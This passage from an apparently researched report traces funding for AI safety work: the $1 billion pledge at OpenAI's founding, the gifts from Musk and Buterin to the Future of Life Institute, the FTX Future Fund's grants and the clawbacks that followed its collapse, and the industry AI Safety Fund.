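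The gap of about $6 million may be support that Musk did not count as money. That would also help explain why accounts differ on when his support ended. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his direct donations stopped in 2017, according to the Daily Journal, while Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* puts his last contribution in 2020, four years before he sued.

Musk's complaint in November 2017 that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions" gives a rough check on the $38 million. It appears in Brockman's private notes, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Excluding Altman's loan, OpenAI had reported about $43 million in contributions by the end of 2017, and 70% of that is about $30 million. Either Musk's percentage was imprecise, or some of the $38 million came later or never appeared among the contributions on the returns.

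The best available figure for Musk's contribution, counting only money, is $38 million. He testified to that amount under oath, and it was well below what he had claimed in public. It is about 29% of everything OpenAI received through 2019, and 3.8% of the $1 billion pledged.

### Why the rest did not come

This pledge had a named recipient that could have tried to claim the money, unlike a general pledge to "AI safety". But OpenAI, not the donors, made the public statement, and it gave only a combined total, so nobody could have worked out from it what Thiel or Infosys owed.

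OpenAI's accounts suggest that it never treated the $1 billion as a firm promise. In 2017 a donor pledged $20 million and paid it the following year. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to the 2018 tax return, explains that the financial statements recorded this gift in 2017, when it was pledged. According to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, the $20 million is the only difference between the 2018 revenue in the financial statements and on the return. The statements therefore treated the other $30 million or so on the return as new income for 2018. If OpenAI had recorded the $1 billion as unconditional promises in 2015, any payments the founding donors made towards it in 2018 would have settled an old promise instead of counting as new income.

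The returns also show no pledges receivable at the end of 2016, but that is weaker evidence because OpenAI's returns also left out the $20 million pledge while it was unpaid.

Musk's emailed offer to cover whatever other donors didn't give was the closest thing to a guarantee. Other donors gave about $90 million, so covering the rest would have cost him about $910 million. OpenAI might have argued that it relied on his offer when it hired researchers, but neither of its published histories mentions any attempt to collect the money.

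The payments depended on Musk's relationship with the other founders. Early in 2017 the founders concluded that their research would eventually need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than they expected to raise in donations, and began discussing a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and he withheld funding during the talks. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Altman testified that the suspension of Musk's quarterly donations left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash".

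Musk's explanation was that he had lost faith in the mission. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him at the trial on whether he had backed off his commitment, he called the questions "unfair" and "misleading" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's account of his motives should be treated with caution, because the company chose which emails and notes to publish while it was fighting him in court. The suspension is better established, because OpenAI's lawyers and Altman both described it in court, and Musk conceded that he had paid far less than the sum he mentioned.

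According to OpenAI, Musk might have resumed his payments in October 2017 if Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had accepted new terms. He wanted two more board seats and a promise from both men that they would stay for a time and not recruit colleagues if they left. They never agreed. In November, Brockman recorded Musk's complaint about the other founding donors: "there are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed". Musk left the board on 21 February 2018. OpenAI announced then that he would continue to donate, although its lawyers later said his direct donations had already stopped.

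OpenAI then tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and received just under $50 million. Of that, $20 million was the pledge from 2017, so new donations came to less than $30 million. OpenAI ended the year with net assets of $2.2 million.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million, and related organisations paid most of the senior staff's compensation. Contributions still reached $33.6 million that year, then almost stopped. Donors had less reason to give once investors could pay for the research. Investors went on to put in far more than the founding donors had announced, including $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023.

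### What the trial settled

Musk's lawsuit produced sworn evidence about the donations but no ruling on what he had promised or what OpenAI owed him. He claimed that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and enriched its leaders by moving to a for-profit structure. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports the defence's answer that OpenAI had spent his donations years earlier and that the gifts were not specific enough to create such a trust.

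On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason (Fortune, 2026). The jury did not consider whether OpenAI had misused the donations. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported in July that Musk had said he would appeal. The May dismissal is the latest known ruling on the donations.

### A failed promise or an unused ceiling

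The $1 billion can be read either as a promise that the donors broke or as an upper limit that nobody meant to reach and that stopped mattering once investors began funding OpenAI.

Some evidence supports reading the $1 billion as a ceiling. OpenAI said at the launch that it would spend little of the money at first, and by the end of 2019 it had spent $94.8 million, or 9.5% of the $1 billion. Musk testified that he had offered to commit "up to" a billion dollars. Donations also passed the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise. Even in November 2017, with Musk's payments suspended, Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

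A pledge of up to $1 billion is useful to a charity only if the donors pay when it needs the money. From 2016 to 2018, OpenAI spent 94% of the contributions it received, so its low spending doesn't show that it had no use for more money. Brockman estimated in his note that it would need at most $150 million for 2018. OpenAI set out to raise $100 million and got half. If the $1 billion had been available, OpenAI could have covered either amount without new donors.

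OpenAI created its for-profit arm after the money had run short, so the arm doesn't explain this shortfall, though it helps to explain why donors gave so little after 2019. OpenAI might not have remained a pure nonprofit even if the donors had paid in full. The unpaid $870 million would have lasted about 17 years at 2018's rate of spending and almost six years at $150 million a year, but less than a year at the billions a year the founders thought they would eventually need.

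The evidence of a broken promise is strongest for Musk, who proposed the $1 billion figure, offered in writing to cover whatever the others did not give, and suspended his payments during a dispute over control. No known document records an individual promise by any of the other eight. They let OpenAI use their names beside the total, but most of them may never have agreed to pay a particular share of it. If OpenAI had announced the $100 million that Altman and Brockman first had in mind, donations through 2019 would have exceeded the pledge by about 30%.

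## Two gifts to the Future of Life Institute, 2015 and 2021

In 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), eleven months before OpenAI named him as a founding donor. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI tokens usually valued at about $665 million. Outsiders can trace most of Musk's gift to named researchers. Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, and it is far harder to find out how much of it has reached anyone outside FLI.

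### Musk's $10 million

FLI announced Musk's gift on 15 January 2015 in a press release that Robohub reposted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). FLI wrote that Musk had "decided to donate" the money for a global research programme. A week later Galef (2015), writing for FLI in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, used the same phrase and also called the gift a pledge.

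FLI then opened a competition for about $6 million of the total. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) says that some 300 applicants asked for $105 million. On 1 July, five and a half months after the announcement, FLI named 37 winning teams. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, wrote that FLI planned to award them about $7 million over three years, with most projects starting by September. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that FLI intended to keep the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas proved most promising.

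The awards exceeded $6 million because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's contribution to this round was capped and that FLI had to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. The even schedule caused trouble with short projects. Suppose FLI had spent $500,000 of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects. Those projects would need nothing in years two and three, and the longer ones had mostly asked for the same amount every year, so $500,000 would go unused in each later year. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for the short projects instead. Its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

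FLI has published three different totals for the round. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The 37 individual awards in the annual report, which range from $20,000 to $1.5 million, add up to $6.70 million. FLI labels these awards as amounts "recommended", so none of the three totals is a record of payments.

Some recipients confirmed their awards. Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) reported a grant of $49,310 for a year's work on forecasting AI, the same sum as on FLI's list. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million for a joint research centre, which roughly matches the $1.5 million award.

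### How much of it researchers received

FLI paid most of the multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. In 2015 it spent $2.9 million, 89% of it on research grants. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) shows spending of $2.6 million in 2016, 84% of it on research. On those figures, researchers had received about $4.8 million by the end of 2016, or 71% of the $6.70 million on the list.

FLI's tax return for 2015 shows spending of $1.7 million, which is $1.2 million less than the report's figure. The difference may be on the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's return, because FLI made grants through a donor-advised fund there. For 2016, the report and FLI's return roughly agree.

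The second round came in July 2018, three and a half years after Musk's announcement. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) counts 181 applications totalling $47 million. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants worth $2.0 million and confirms that both rounds came out of Musk's original $10 million.

Together, the two rounds account for about $7.5 million to $8 million of Musk's money, depending on whether his share of the first was $6 million or the $5.5 million left after subtracting Open Philanthropy's grant from the list's total. If FLI paid every award in full, the disbursement ratio is 75% to 80%. Musk may never have paid the other $2 million or so, or FLI may have spent it on something other than these grants. FLI's tax returns show $10.4 million in contributions from 2015 to 2018, but that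 includes other donors' gifts, so the returns don't show which happened.

It is less certain how much extra safety research the money bought. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy judged that eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Its staff had also grown more worried about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued research the applicants were already doing. But many three-year projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect to pay for one graduate student. FLI had capped universities' overhead charges at 15% and urged finalists to cut their budgets. That let it fund more teams, but Open Philanthropy thought the pressure might have contributed to some strong applicants withdrawing.

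### What the tokens were worth

Buterin's gift was in Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency that began as something of a joke. Its anonymous founder, Ryoshi, claimed to have given Buterin half the coins when he created it in August 2020. According to Fortune (2021), Ryoshi wrote that Shiba would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin didn't sell. The price therefore depended partly on that half staying off the market.

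The usual way to value such a holding is to multiply the number of tokens by the latest price. But that price comes from recent trades, which may be tiny compared with the holding. Suppose a charity receives one million tokens when the latest price is $1, so the gift has a headline value of $1 million. Buyers are offering $1 each for the first 100,000 tokens, 80 cents for the next 200,000, 50 cents for another 300,000 and 20 cents for the last 400,000. If the charity sells everything immediately, it receives:

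$100,000 + $160,000 + $150,000 + $80,000 = $490,000

The charity gets 49% of the headline value, and the latest price is 20 cents. Selling slowly gives new buyers time to appear, but the price may fall before the charity finishes selling. Other holders who expect the sale may also sell first.

In May 2021 Buterin also donated about 10% of the available SHIB coins to a Covid relief fund for India. SHIB's price fell 33% in response, cutting nearly $4 billion from the coins' total market value. Two other tokens he donated, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell 44% and 57%.

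FLI still raised a large part of the headline value. Its 2021 tax return, available through ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, shows $670.5 million in contributions and a $123.6 million loss on the sale of assets. If the whole loss came from Buterin's tokens, FLI received roughly $540 million for them, about 81% of their $665 million paper value. The return doesn't separate the effect of FLI's own selling from other changes in the price.

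Press accounts give a lower figure. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) reports that FLI raised roughly $500 million, and that Buterin had expected $10 million to $25 million. The headline value overstated the proceeds by perhaps a quarter to a third, and the proceeds were at least 20 times what he had expected. For an asset like this, the best figure is what the recipient received from selling it, and the headline value is only an estimate until then.

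### Where the second gift went

Buterin's disbursement ratio was 100% as soon as he transferred the tokens, but that ratio doesn't measure how much researchers received. The figures below, in millions of dollars, cover all of FLI's money, including other donors' gifts.

| Year | Contributions | Grants to other organisations | Total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 670.5 | no figure | 16.1 | 537.1 |
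| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | no figure | 26.7 | 46.2 | no figure |

The contributions, net assets and spending through 2024 come from the tax returns. The grants for 2022 and 2023 are from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, which FLI filed with the German parliament's lobbying register, and the 2025 figures are from FLI's *Finances*. The 2024 grants figure is less reliable because it comes from Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, an automated summary of tax data that names the wrong type of return.

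Much of the $372.7 million in 2022, which looks like a very large round of grants, probably went to a related organisation that holds it as an endowment. FLI's statement does not name the recipients. However, FLI describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, and it reports using "funds functioning as an endowment" to cover the gap between its income and its spending in 2025. FLI's own net assets could not have covered much of that gap, because they were $5.1 million at the end of 2024 and FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, when it did little fundraising. Its tax returns also show that a related organisation paid its president, Max Tegmark, in 2023 and 2024.

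If that explanation is right, the $372.7 million only moved from one part of the same group to another, and no researcher had received any of it at that point. A tracker that counted it as AI safety grants would be badly wrong, since the sum is about two-thirds of what Manifund estimates the funders in its table gave in 2025.

FLI also lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, about 28% of what it held at the start of the year. By comparison, it spent about $102 million in total from 2021 to 2025, excluding the $372.7 million. The statement doesn't identify the investments.

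The 2025 grants are also hard to trace. FLI reports giving $26.7 million to charitable organisations that year, but its public list contains eight grants totalling $7.08 million, about 26% of that amount. The other $19.6 million may include grants FLI chose not to list, or more transfers to related organisations. Readers can check only the $7.08 million against named recipients, and some of those recipients may spend the money on work other than research.

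FLI doesn't report on its finances page how much of the endowment remains. If all $372.7 million went into the endowment, and FLI's $21.1 million of contributions in 2024 and all its 2025 spending came out of it, about $305 million would remain. This rough estimate excludes investment gains or losses and any spending by the related organisation itself. The true figure could be very different, because every step is an assumption.

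### Holding the money and choosing how to use it

FLI keeps an endowment mainly to stay independent. It refuses money from governments, large technology companies and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The AI companies it names include SpaceXAI, which belongs to Musk, the donor who paid for FLI's first grants. FLI criticises AI companies, so it has good reason to want funding they can't influence. An endowment also lets it hire staff without having to raise money for their salaries every year.

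There was also a practical case for holding the money in 2021. FLI's first competition awarded about $7 million, so spending $540 million would have taken more than 75 competitions of that size. Applicants in 2015 asked for 15 times what FLI awarded, but Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first stage than FLI had led it to expect. Spending hundreds of millions of dollars within a year or two could have meant funding a lot of weak work.

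This argument had weakened by 2025, when other funders were giving the field hundreds of millions of dollars a year. FLI has also begun to spend faster. As a public charity, it doesn't have to meet the 5% payout rule, but the rule is a useful comparison. Five percent of $372.7 million is $18.6 million, slightly more than FLI spent in either 2023 or 2024. In 2025 it spent about 12% of the $372.7 million, or less if some of that spending was transfers within the group.

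Buterin's public criticism is mainly about how FLI uses the money. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that in March 2026 he said he was no longer closely aligned with FLI. He objected that it had moved from a broad programme on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He also thought some of the policies it supported relied on fragile safeguards, such as restrictions built into AI models and into equipment for making biological material.

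FLI's accounts partly support his description. In 2025 FLI spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than the $5.0 million it spent on its own staff. In 2015, when it relied almost entirely on volunteers, 3% of its spending went to outreach and 89% to research grants. But grants were still the largest item in 2025, at 58% of spending, and the accounts don't divide them between research and advocacy. FLI may also believe that changing the law will reduce the danger more than another research grant would.

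FLI calls Buterin's gift unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. This protects FLI if he changes his mind, but it also means he can't require FLI to fund research, even though he gave most of the money. Musk's gift had a stated purpose and a yearly spending limit, which made it awkward to administer but produced a list of researchers and amounts that outsiders can still check.

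## The FTX Future Fund, 2022

FTX was a company that held customers' money and let them trade cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was worth $26 billion at his peak and said publicly that he planned to give it away. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation, the company's philanthropic arm, launched the Future Fund to pay for projects that could improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI safety. Within months, the fund published the names of many recipients and the amounts. But it had probably paid only about half of what it had approved when FTX collapsed that November, and dozens of nonprofits later gave back FTX money.

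### A plan, a ceiling and a small staff

According to the launch announcement, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund planned to distribute "at least $100M this year" and could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion. More than a year later, Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the fund had aimed to spend up to $1 billion in 2022, though the announcement had given that figure only as a ceiling.

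The EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists five people who ran the fund: Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Beckstead had made grants at Open Philanthropy. MacAskill, a philosopher, helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. According to Deccan Herald's *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, reprinted from The New York Times, MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate, and had advised him then to earn a fortune and donate most of it instead of working on animal welfare directly.

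Five people could not investigate $100 million of grants a year in the usual way, so the fund tested two faster methods, described in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). One was an open call that ran for three weeks from 28 February and drew more than 1,700 applications. The staff decided on most of them within about two weeks and funded 69, or 4%.

The other method was regranting, in which the fund gave outsiders budgets and let them find projects. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 regrantors. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. When a regrantor recommended a project, the staff screened it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One approval took less than 24 hours, which let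 a law student accept a grant for biosecurity work before a law firm's offer expired.

Beckstead and colleagues judged that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor, so quick approval was not necessarily careless. But they were assessing their own programme after only a few months, and they said it was too early to tell how much money had been wasted.

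### What the fund had approved

By June, after four months, the fund had approved 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, more than its $100 million minimum. The table shows how it chose them, with amounts in millions of dollars. The fund rounded its figures, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Who found the project | Grants and investments | Amount | Of which AI: number | Of which AI: amount |
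|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The fund's staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| Regrantors | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

AI therefore received about 15% of the money. More than half of that came through regrantors, who gave AI about 35% of the money they allocated, while the fund's staff gave it about 7% of theirs. The fund spent more on biosecurity ($30 million) and on building the effective altruism movement ($34 million) than on AI.

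The $20 million figure for AI safety is approximate. The largest regrant listed was $5 million to Ought, for a research assistant built on language models. The fund argued that this work would help people supervise AI systems, but someone with a narrower definition of safety might leave it out. The staff also gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research is discussed, but that grant may be counted under effective altruism instead. The fund gave another $15 million to Longview for its own grantmaking, and trackers may count that money twice.

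Fortune (2022) reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. In June the staff had expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon, which would account for most of the increase. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the amount earmarked for AI safety at $30 million, which would be about 19% of the September total. It lists separately the $500 million invested in the AI company Anthropic. Adding that investment to the grants would make FTX's AI safety philanthropy look almost 18 times as large as it was.

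### What it had paid when FTX failed

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, filed for bankruptcy that month after misusing customers' funds, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for the fraud (Fortune, 2024).

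The fund never published a final list of payments. In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. The Times could not tell how much of this had reached recipients and how much was still due in instalments. But $90 million is less than the $160 million the fund had approved by September, so it probably refers to payments.

Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that about $90 million of promised grants would never be paid. If the fund had also paid $90 million, it must have approved about $180 million in grants by November. That is plausible, since it had another ten weeks to make grants after the September count. If it approved nothing more in those weeks, it had paid only about $70 million.

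On the $90 million estimate, the fund had disbursed 90% of its planned minimum and 9% of its ceiling. By 10 November, about 84% of the time between the launch and the end of the year had passed, so $84 million of the minimum was due on an even schedule. That puts the schedule-adjusted ratio at about 107%. Someone who had calculated this ratio on 1 November would also have found the fund ahead of its plan.

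The loss to AI safety groups is harder to estimate. If the fund left half of the money in every category unpaid, these groups never received about $15 million of the $30 million for AI safety. The loss may have been smaller, because funders are more likely to pay small grants all at once, and in June the average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with about $600,000 for all other grants.

The effect on recipients depended on what they had already done in expectation of the money. Howcroft reports that a Cambridge student dropped out after an FTX grant fell through. Larger recipients often had multi-year grants. The news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant for pandemic reporting from Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's charities. It had received a third and expected the rest in April 2023 and April 2024, but the charity put those payments on hold. ProPublica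 said it would continue the work with other resources, which a new research group with one funder could not have done.

Some of the lost money had never been assigned to a recipient. The fund had "set aside" more than $100 million for regrantors, who had used $31 million by mid-June. The rest had been budgeted but not approved as grants, so the estimate of $90 million in unpaid grants probably excludes whatever was left of it. The money set aside was not held in a separate account. When the Times asked Bankman-Fried in October whether he had an endowment for his giving, he said it was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not liquid enough.

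Other donors filled some of the gaps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy granted ARC the same amount, which it describes as general support over two years. The matching amount and the timing suggest that this grant replaced the FTX money, though Open Philanthropy doesn't say so. ARC said at the time that it had supporters who were happy to fill the gap.

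### Clawbacks and settlements

FTX's new managers soon asked for the gifts back, including from recipients who had been paid in full. Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* reports that they threatened to sue those who refused for the money plus interest. By April 2023 some researchers were trying to return money before anyone ordered them to. The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reports that the University of Toronto was returning its grant in full, while two other Canadian universities would not disclose their plans.

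US bankruptcy law allows such demands even when the recipient has done nothing wrong. The administrators of a bankrupt company's estate can recover money paid out in the two years before the filing if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return. A landlord who took FTX's rent in good faith could answer that FTX had the use of the building, but a charity has normally given the donor nothing of comparable value, so its good faith is a much weaker defence. All the Future Fund's grants fell within the two years, because the fund was less than nine months old when FTX filed for bankruptcy.

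According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. They recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, and concluded that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth. Even so, according to the post, many recipients of less than $50,000 had received demands.

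The $70 million is half of the $140 million that the whole foundation said it had given away. It includes gifts that did not come from the Future Fund, so it can't be subtracted from the fund's $90 million. The table shows what is known about organisations that worked on AI safety or supported people who did.

| Organisation | FTX money at issue | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million | Paid the estate the full amount it had received in 2022 |
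| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Estate sought information in October 2023; outcome unknown |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | about $4 million | Estate sued in May 2024; later settled for an unknown sum |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Returned by 2024, less legal and administrative costs |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | no figure | Returned all of it after settlement proceedings |

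The largest of these sums, a payment of $26,786,503 according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, had little to do with AI research. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed several projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. The American charity's share was mostly for the Centre and Longview, with about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. One commenter under *habryka's Quick takes* thought Effective Ventures had most likely concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 payments. It kept the smaller gifts it had received in 2018 and 2019.

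*Funding from FTX*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that ARC's grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and should be returned whether or not the law required it. ARC said returning the grant was an easy decision because it had spent little of the money and could raise more. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also returned all of its FTX money. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* describes the FTX estate's request for information about the $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, five times ARC's grant.

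Lightcone says that before the collapse it had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million from FTX on offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as FTX had intended. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, apparently about $700,000, and says the estate rejected this without a counter-offer. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that the estate sued Lightcone and the charity through which it operated on 13 May 2024. Lightcone says that it ran out of money in early 2023 and that Open Philanthropy declined to pay for a settlement. The forum user CinnasVerses quotes a later statement that "Jaan", presumably Jaan Tallinn, helped to fund one. The evidence is thin, but if the statement is correct, a donor to AI safety helped to pay FTX's creditors for work that Lightcone had finished years earlier.

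Clawbacks also distort the records. A database that lists FTX's grant to ARC and Open Philanthropy's grant of the same size shows $2.5 million in total, although ARC returned nearly all of FTX's money. The archived copy of the Future Fund's website that Trace uses was saved before the collapse, so it doesn't show which grants the fund failed to pay or which ones recipients returned. Totals for 2022 that rely on it will be too high unless someone has corrected them.

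In October 2024 FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full. ARC had said in 2022 that it might reconsider if this happened. Anyone who returned a grant purely out of concern for customers may feel that the money would have done more good in research. But nobody could have counted on full repayment in 2022, and FTX also owed money to people other than its customers.

### Whether recipients could have known

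Two organisations refused the fund's money before FTX collapsed. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after what it called due diligence checks. The research organisation MITRE declined $485,000 for work on biological weapons and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. Neither would tell Bloomberg News why. They may have seen a financial risk, or disliked the terms or the link to cryptocurrency, so their refusals are weak evidence that outsiders could have detected the fraud.

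Ridge Barker, a lawyer at Withers, defended the recipients. He told Bloomberg News that Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had all investigated FTX with far greater resources and invested anyway. A charity applying for $100,000 could not have been expected to find what they had missed. This argument is convincing about the fraud itself, because no outsider could have learned from the fund's grant lists that FTX was misusing customers' deposits.

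It is less convincing about the risk of relying on one company. Investors in FTX were judging whether its shares might rise, and a venture fund can absorb the loss of its whole stake in one company if its other investments do well. Recipients needed to know whether the foundation would have cash for next year's instalment, and they didn't have to uncover a crime to assess that. A collapse in cryptocurrency prices could have stopped the payments without any fraud, and prices were already falling in 2022.

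Some of the relevant facts were available. The foundation's website named its board members: Caroline Ellison, the head of Alameda, and two senior FTX executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. None of them was independent of the business that supplied the money. In May 2022, 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on vaccines, received $25,000 from North Dimension Inc., which turned out to be one of the bankrupt FTX companies. A recipient could have asked why its grant came from a company it had never heard of. Bankman-Fried's remark about having no endowment would have been the clearest warning, but he made it only a month before the collapse.

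The staff's reputations probably made such questions seem unnecessary. Beckstead and MacAskill knew the field well and could judge whether a project was worth funding, but their expertise was not evidence about the state of FTX's accounts. Both also advised Longview and were trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's largest recipients, so the people at those organisations best placed to ask hard questions about the donor were working for his foundation. The two organisations together received about $29 million, or 22% of everything the fund had approved by June.

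If Bankman-Fried had endowed an independent foundation with $500 million of honestly earned money in 2021, a later fall in cryptocurrency prices would not have stopped its grants. But if the money had come from an insolvent company, it could still have been recovered for creditors, just as the grants could. The estate's suit against Lightcone also names the FTX Foundation as a defendant.

Recipients could protect themselves better against late or missing payments than against clawbacks. They could wait for each instalment to arrive before hiring staff with it, or find a second funder, as ARC had. Keeping a year's money in reserve would have covered a missed payment, but the estate could have claimed any of the reserve that came from FTX. Small groups would have found all of this difficult in 2022, when the fund was offering applicants an answer in three days and urging them to be ambitious.

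## Company pledges of cash, computing power and product access, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have also promised to support safety work by outsiders with cash, computing power and access to products. Most evidence about the cash comes from recipients and from the tax returns of OpenAI's nonprofit.

### The AI Safety Fund

On 25 October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the fund at "more than $10 million".

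Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists four contributors besides the companies: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. OpenAI's is the only company payment visible in a tax return. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows $1,000,000 for the fund, paid to Meridian Prime, which administered it. That is at most a tenth of the announced total, although OpenAI's for-profit company could have paid more. The two foundations' returns should list their grants to Meridian Prime, which could help an outsider narrow down how much the companies gave.

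The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants came in April 2024. The fund chose whom to approach, and the grants paid for new ways to test what AI models can do and what risks they pose. The Frontier Model Forum promised to name the recipients in July, but its announcement, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, gave no amounts.

The second round took much longer. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) invited proposals on biosecurity in November 2024, and other calls covered cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Applications closed in January 2025, according to an older version of Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In June the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum named 11 recipients on 11 December 2025, about eleven months after applications closed and more than two years after the fund's launch. The change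 of administrator may explain some of the delay.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the 11 recipients "have received more than $5 million", an average of about $450,000 each. If the Forum means it has paid the full amount, the disbursement ratio is about 50%, excluding the first round, whose size is unknown. The founders set no deadline for spending the money, so a schedule-adjusted ratio can't be calculated.

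Recipients' statements and work provide some confirmation. FAR.AI, one of the 11, named the fund among its supporters in January 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. SecureBio finished the test in early 2025, before the Forum announced the second round of grants.

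The fund now appears to be spending the last of its money. The current version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* mentions no open call or new contributions, and its latest news is from December 2025. The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects", but it has not announced that the fund is closing.

The change of administrator also made the fund less independent. Its grants pay researchers to test AI models, including those of the companies that founded the Forum. A separate organisation ran the fund until June 2025, but the companies' own industry body now runs it. This gives the companies more influence over which weaknesses researchers are paid to look for, though it doesn't affect how much researchers receive.

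### Superalignment Fast Grants

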